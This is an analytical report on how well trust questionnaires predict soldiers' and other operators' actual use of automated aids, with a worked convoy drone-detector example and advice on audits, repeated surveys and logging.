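The most direct test of TOAST used a simple sorting game. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, recruited people online to sort boxes containing live cartridges or empty casings, a task that an automated aid called Helper could do instead. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the 294 participants whose data they analysed, and 60% of the time for the rest.

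Participants first decided box by box whether to let Helper sort. They then decided in blocks of four, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake. They completed TOAST at the start, between the two stages and at the end.

During the first stage, the scores depended on Helper's accuracy. They fell among participants with the 60% accurate version and held steady among those with the 90% accurate version. After the second stage, they fell in both groups. But the final scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with Porter and Fealing's measure of reliance.

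This is weaker evidence against TOAST than it looks. Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how steeply a participant's tendency to sort by hand rose with the penalty, so someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both score zero. They also compared reliance with a questionnaire that participants completed afterwards, whereas a forecast would have to use answers collected beforehand. Their own explanation is that participants saw the penalties in random order and may have based later decisions on the first ones.

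Still, the experiment does not support the claim that TOAST predicts use. Three months earlier, a summary of a presentation by Porter and Fealing had prematurely recommended TOAST for any person using any system, including to predict when operators will misuse or disuse the system.

The evidence for the Jian trust scale concerns what people say they will do. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two studies, each with 270 people, who read descriptions of products such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Trust scores were higher when the description made the product more competent or more honest. Statistical models that included the scores explained over 70% of the variation in how willing people said they were to use the product.

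The strong relationship between trust and intention to use may come partly from the method, since people rated both in one sitting, about a product they had never used. Intentions can also differ from actual use. An officer may sincerely intend to keep the watch alarm on but change his mind at three in the morning.

The Army has been developing a survey for AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a table-top wargame to live firing. Soldiers compared the machine with a human "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. These questions address soldiers' worries more directly than a general statement about confidence does.

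However, Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of the survey may not measure trust clearly. Their analysis of three of the events produced four factors. The first three were how well the machine worked and followed the mission plan, how negligent or dangerous it was, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because it counted against the overall measure although its questions were favourable to the machine. Some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once. The researchers also measured how much soldiers relied on the weapons in a simulator, but they report no comparison with the survey answers, so this survey has not been shown to predict later use either.

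Other measures of trust also seem to be only weakly related to dependence on automation. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. People who trust automation more than their colleagues do don't necessarily depend on it more.

Trust may still affect use even when the two are only weakly related across operators. Each operator's trust and use could both fall when a device became less accurate, but differences in how generously people rate trust could hide this pattern when operators are compared with one another. Testers can partly avoid this problem by comparing each operator's trust and use under different conditions. They should also stop treating trust scores as a substitute for observing what operators do.

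### Trust by task and condition

Porter and colleagues note that operators often answer "It depends" when asked whether they trust a system, and recommend measuring trust separately for each task and set of conditions. An overall score can't show whether trust is well calibrated, meaning high where the system performs well and low where it performs badly. For example, a soldier who trusts a detector completely by day and hardly at all at night may give it a middling overall score that matches neither level of trust.

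Researchers can reword questions to suit a particular machine and task, but *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validation. However, early findings from Lee, Chiou and colleagues, in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (2025), suggest that such tailoring makes the answers easier to interpret. Their questionnaire covers how well a machine supports the people who work with it, and they are still studying how it relates to behaviour.

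A sensible compromise is to keep the statements as written and change only the instructions, for example by telling soldiers to answer about driving at night. Testers should still check that the answers behave as expected after this change. Using TOAST for four conditions also requires 36 ratings, which a tired crew may fill in carelessly. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version of the Jian scale that would need only 12, and its scores predicted people's stated intentions much as the full scale's did.

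### Four diagnoses

Trust scores are much more useful alongside measures of performance and use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, points out that a trust score alone, whether high or low, cannot establish good judgement. Good judgement depends on whether trust changes with the evidence and whether the person's actions suit the risk.

The table below divides the convoy's 40 trips by condition. The detection rates come from separate trials in which crews had to use the detector. For simplicity, we assume that soldiers watching by eye spot half the drones in any conditions, and that the detector gives so many false alarms in towns that it distracts them.

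| Conditions | Drones the detector found | Average trust (1 to 7) | Trips with detector on | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, day | 95% | 6.0 | 13 of 14 | Sound use |
| Towns | 20% | 2.1 | 2 of 8 | Justified non-use |
| Open country, night | 90% | 2.4 | 2 of 7 | Unjustified non-use |
| Heavy rain | 25% | 5.8 | 11 of 11 | Over-reliance |

The crews broke the order to use the detector about equally often in towns and at night, but the two cases need different remedies. In towns, the commander should change the order or the engineers should fix the detector. At night, the commander should try to get crews to use it. They may not trust it, perhaps because they have never run it at night for long enough to find out that it works. If so, he could show them the trial results.

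If the crews had rated the detector at 6 for night driving and still left it off, distrust would be an unlikely explanation. Testers should then look for another reason, such as a bright screen that could give away the convoy's position.

The diagnosis for heavy rain also requires video of the crew. The order requires them to leave the detector on, which is fine if they also keep a lookout. If the video shows that they have stopped watching the sky, they are over-relying on a device that misses three drones in four. An inspector who looked only at use would have picked heavy rain as the best row in the table.

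Crews may also use a system they distrust. They could be obeying an order they think is mistaken, and may stop once nobody is checking. They might also be rechecking everything the system does.

These diagnoses are provisional because each row has so few trips. Two trips out of seven gives an interval of about 8% to 64%, even before allowing for crews' habits. The table is best used to decide what to investigate next.

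### Checking again after fielding

Crews in service will be less familiar with the detector than the test crews were, and the enemy may change its drones. Porter and colleagues want developers and evaluators to keep receiving recorded data after fielding, and the same data could support regular audits of use.

Auditors should choose trips at random from the gate register and compare each with the detector's log. If they look only at trips on which something went wrong, they will miss ordinary trips, as accident investigators do. They should also inspect some detectors in person, because the log won't show that somebody has taped over the speaker.

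Small audits can't reliably detect small changes in use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, an auditor needs about 350 independent trips from before the change and 350 from after. Observers could hardly ride along on that many trips, but automatic logs could cover them.

Trust also needs to be measured repeatedly, preferably by surveying the same people. In one series of Army exercises, Mezzacappa and colleagues surveyed 11 members of a platoon before and after training on a drone, and again after platoon and company missions. A single survey at the end could not have shown whether training or experience had changed their views. Even repeated surveys can miss brief changes in trust. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about questionnaires that people complete after working with a robot.

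The interval between surveys should depend on how quickly operators gain experience. Porter and Fealing's participants settled into a steady pattern of using Helper after about 15 decisions on average, though 12% never did. They made those decisions within minutes, but a convoy crew that gets one alert a week would take about three and a half months to get 15.

The published questionnaires lack evidence about later use. Auditors will have that evidence if they link each operator's answers to later logs, using code numbers instead of names.

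Interviews can uncover reasons for non-use that don't appear in the logs, provided people feel free to admit breaking a rule. The interviewer should come from outside the chain of command and keep names out of the notes. Asking a soldier to describe his last trip will probably produce a more honest answer than asking whether he follows orders.

An auditor could keep informants anonymous and still publish results that are easier to check than IDA's footnote. He could report how many people he interviewed, what kinds of unit they came from, which equipment they discussed and how many gave each reason for leaving it off. These details wouldn't identify anyone if the groups were large enough, but with only eight crews, he may have to leave out the type of unit.

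### The objection to logging

If crews know that managers count the hours a detector is on, they have a reason to switch it on and turn down the volume. The log then shows nearly perfect use even though the detector protects nobody. Crews who expect punishment may also stop giving honest reasons for non-use, which are the audit's most informative source, so managers could end up knowing less than they did before they had a log.

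The objection is strongest when the log records only one easily faked thing. Also recording the volume and the response to each alert makes faking harder, though a determined crew can still press buttons without looking up. Auditors can also test for token use. Suppose the detector is on for 70% of trips before managers announce that they will read the logs, and 95% afterwards. If crews on the additional trips rarely respond to alerts, most of the increase is probably token use.

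Keeping evaluation separate from discipline would help more. Evaluators could receive logs without names and report only on groups of crews, while commanders enforced the order to use the system through ordinary inspections. A commander might never learn which crew was putting a convoy at risk, though he could still find out through inspections. The evaluators would have a better chance of learning whether the crew had a good reason for not using the system.

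Evaluators may not be able to keep their records separate from an investigation after someone dies. If a convoy loses a truck, investigators will want to know whose detector was off, and a court may be able to demand the records whatever the evaluators promised. Offering crews complete immunity would therefore be dishonest. The service should tell them in advance who can see the data and in what circumstances names will be disclosed, and accept that some will be less candid as a result.
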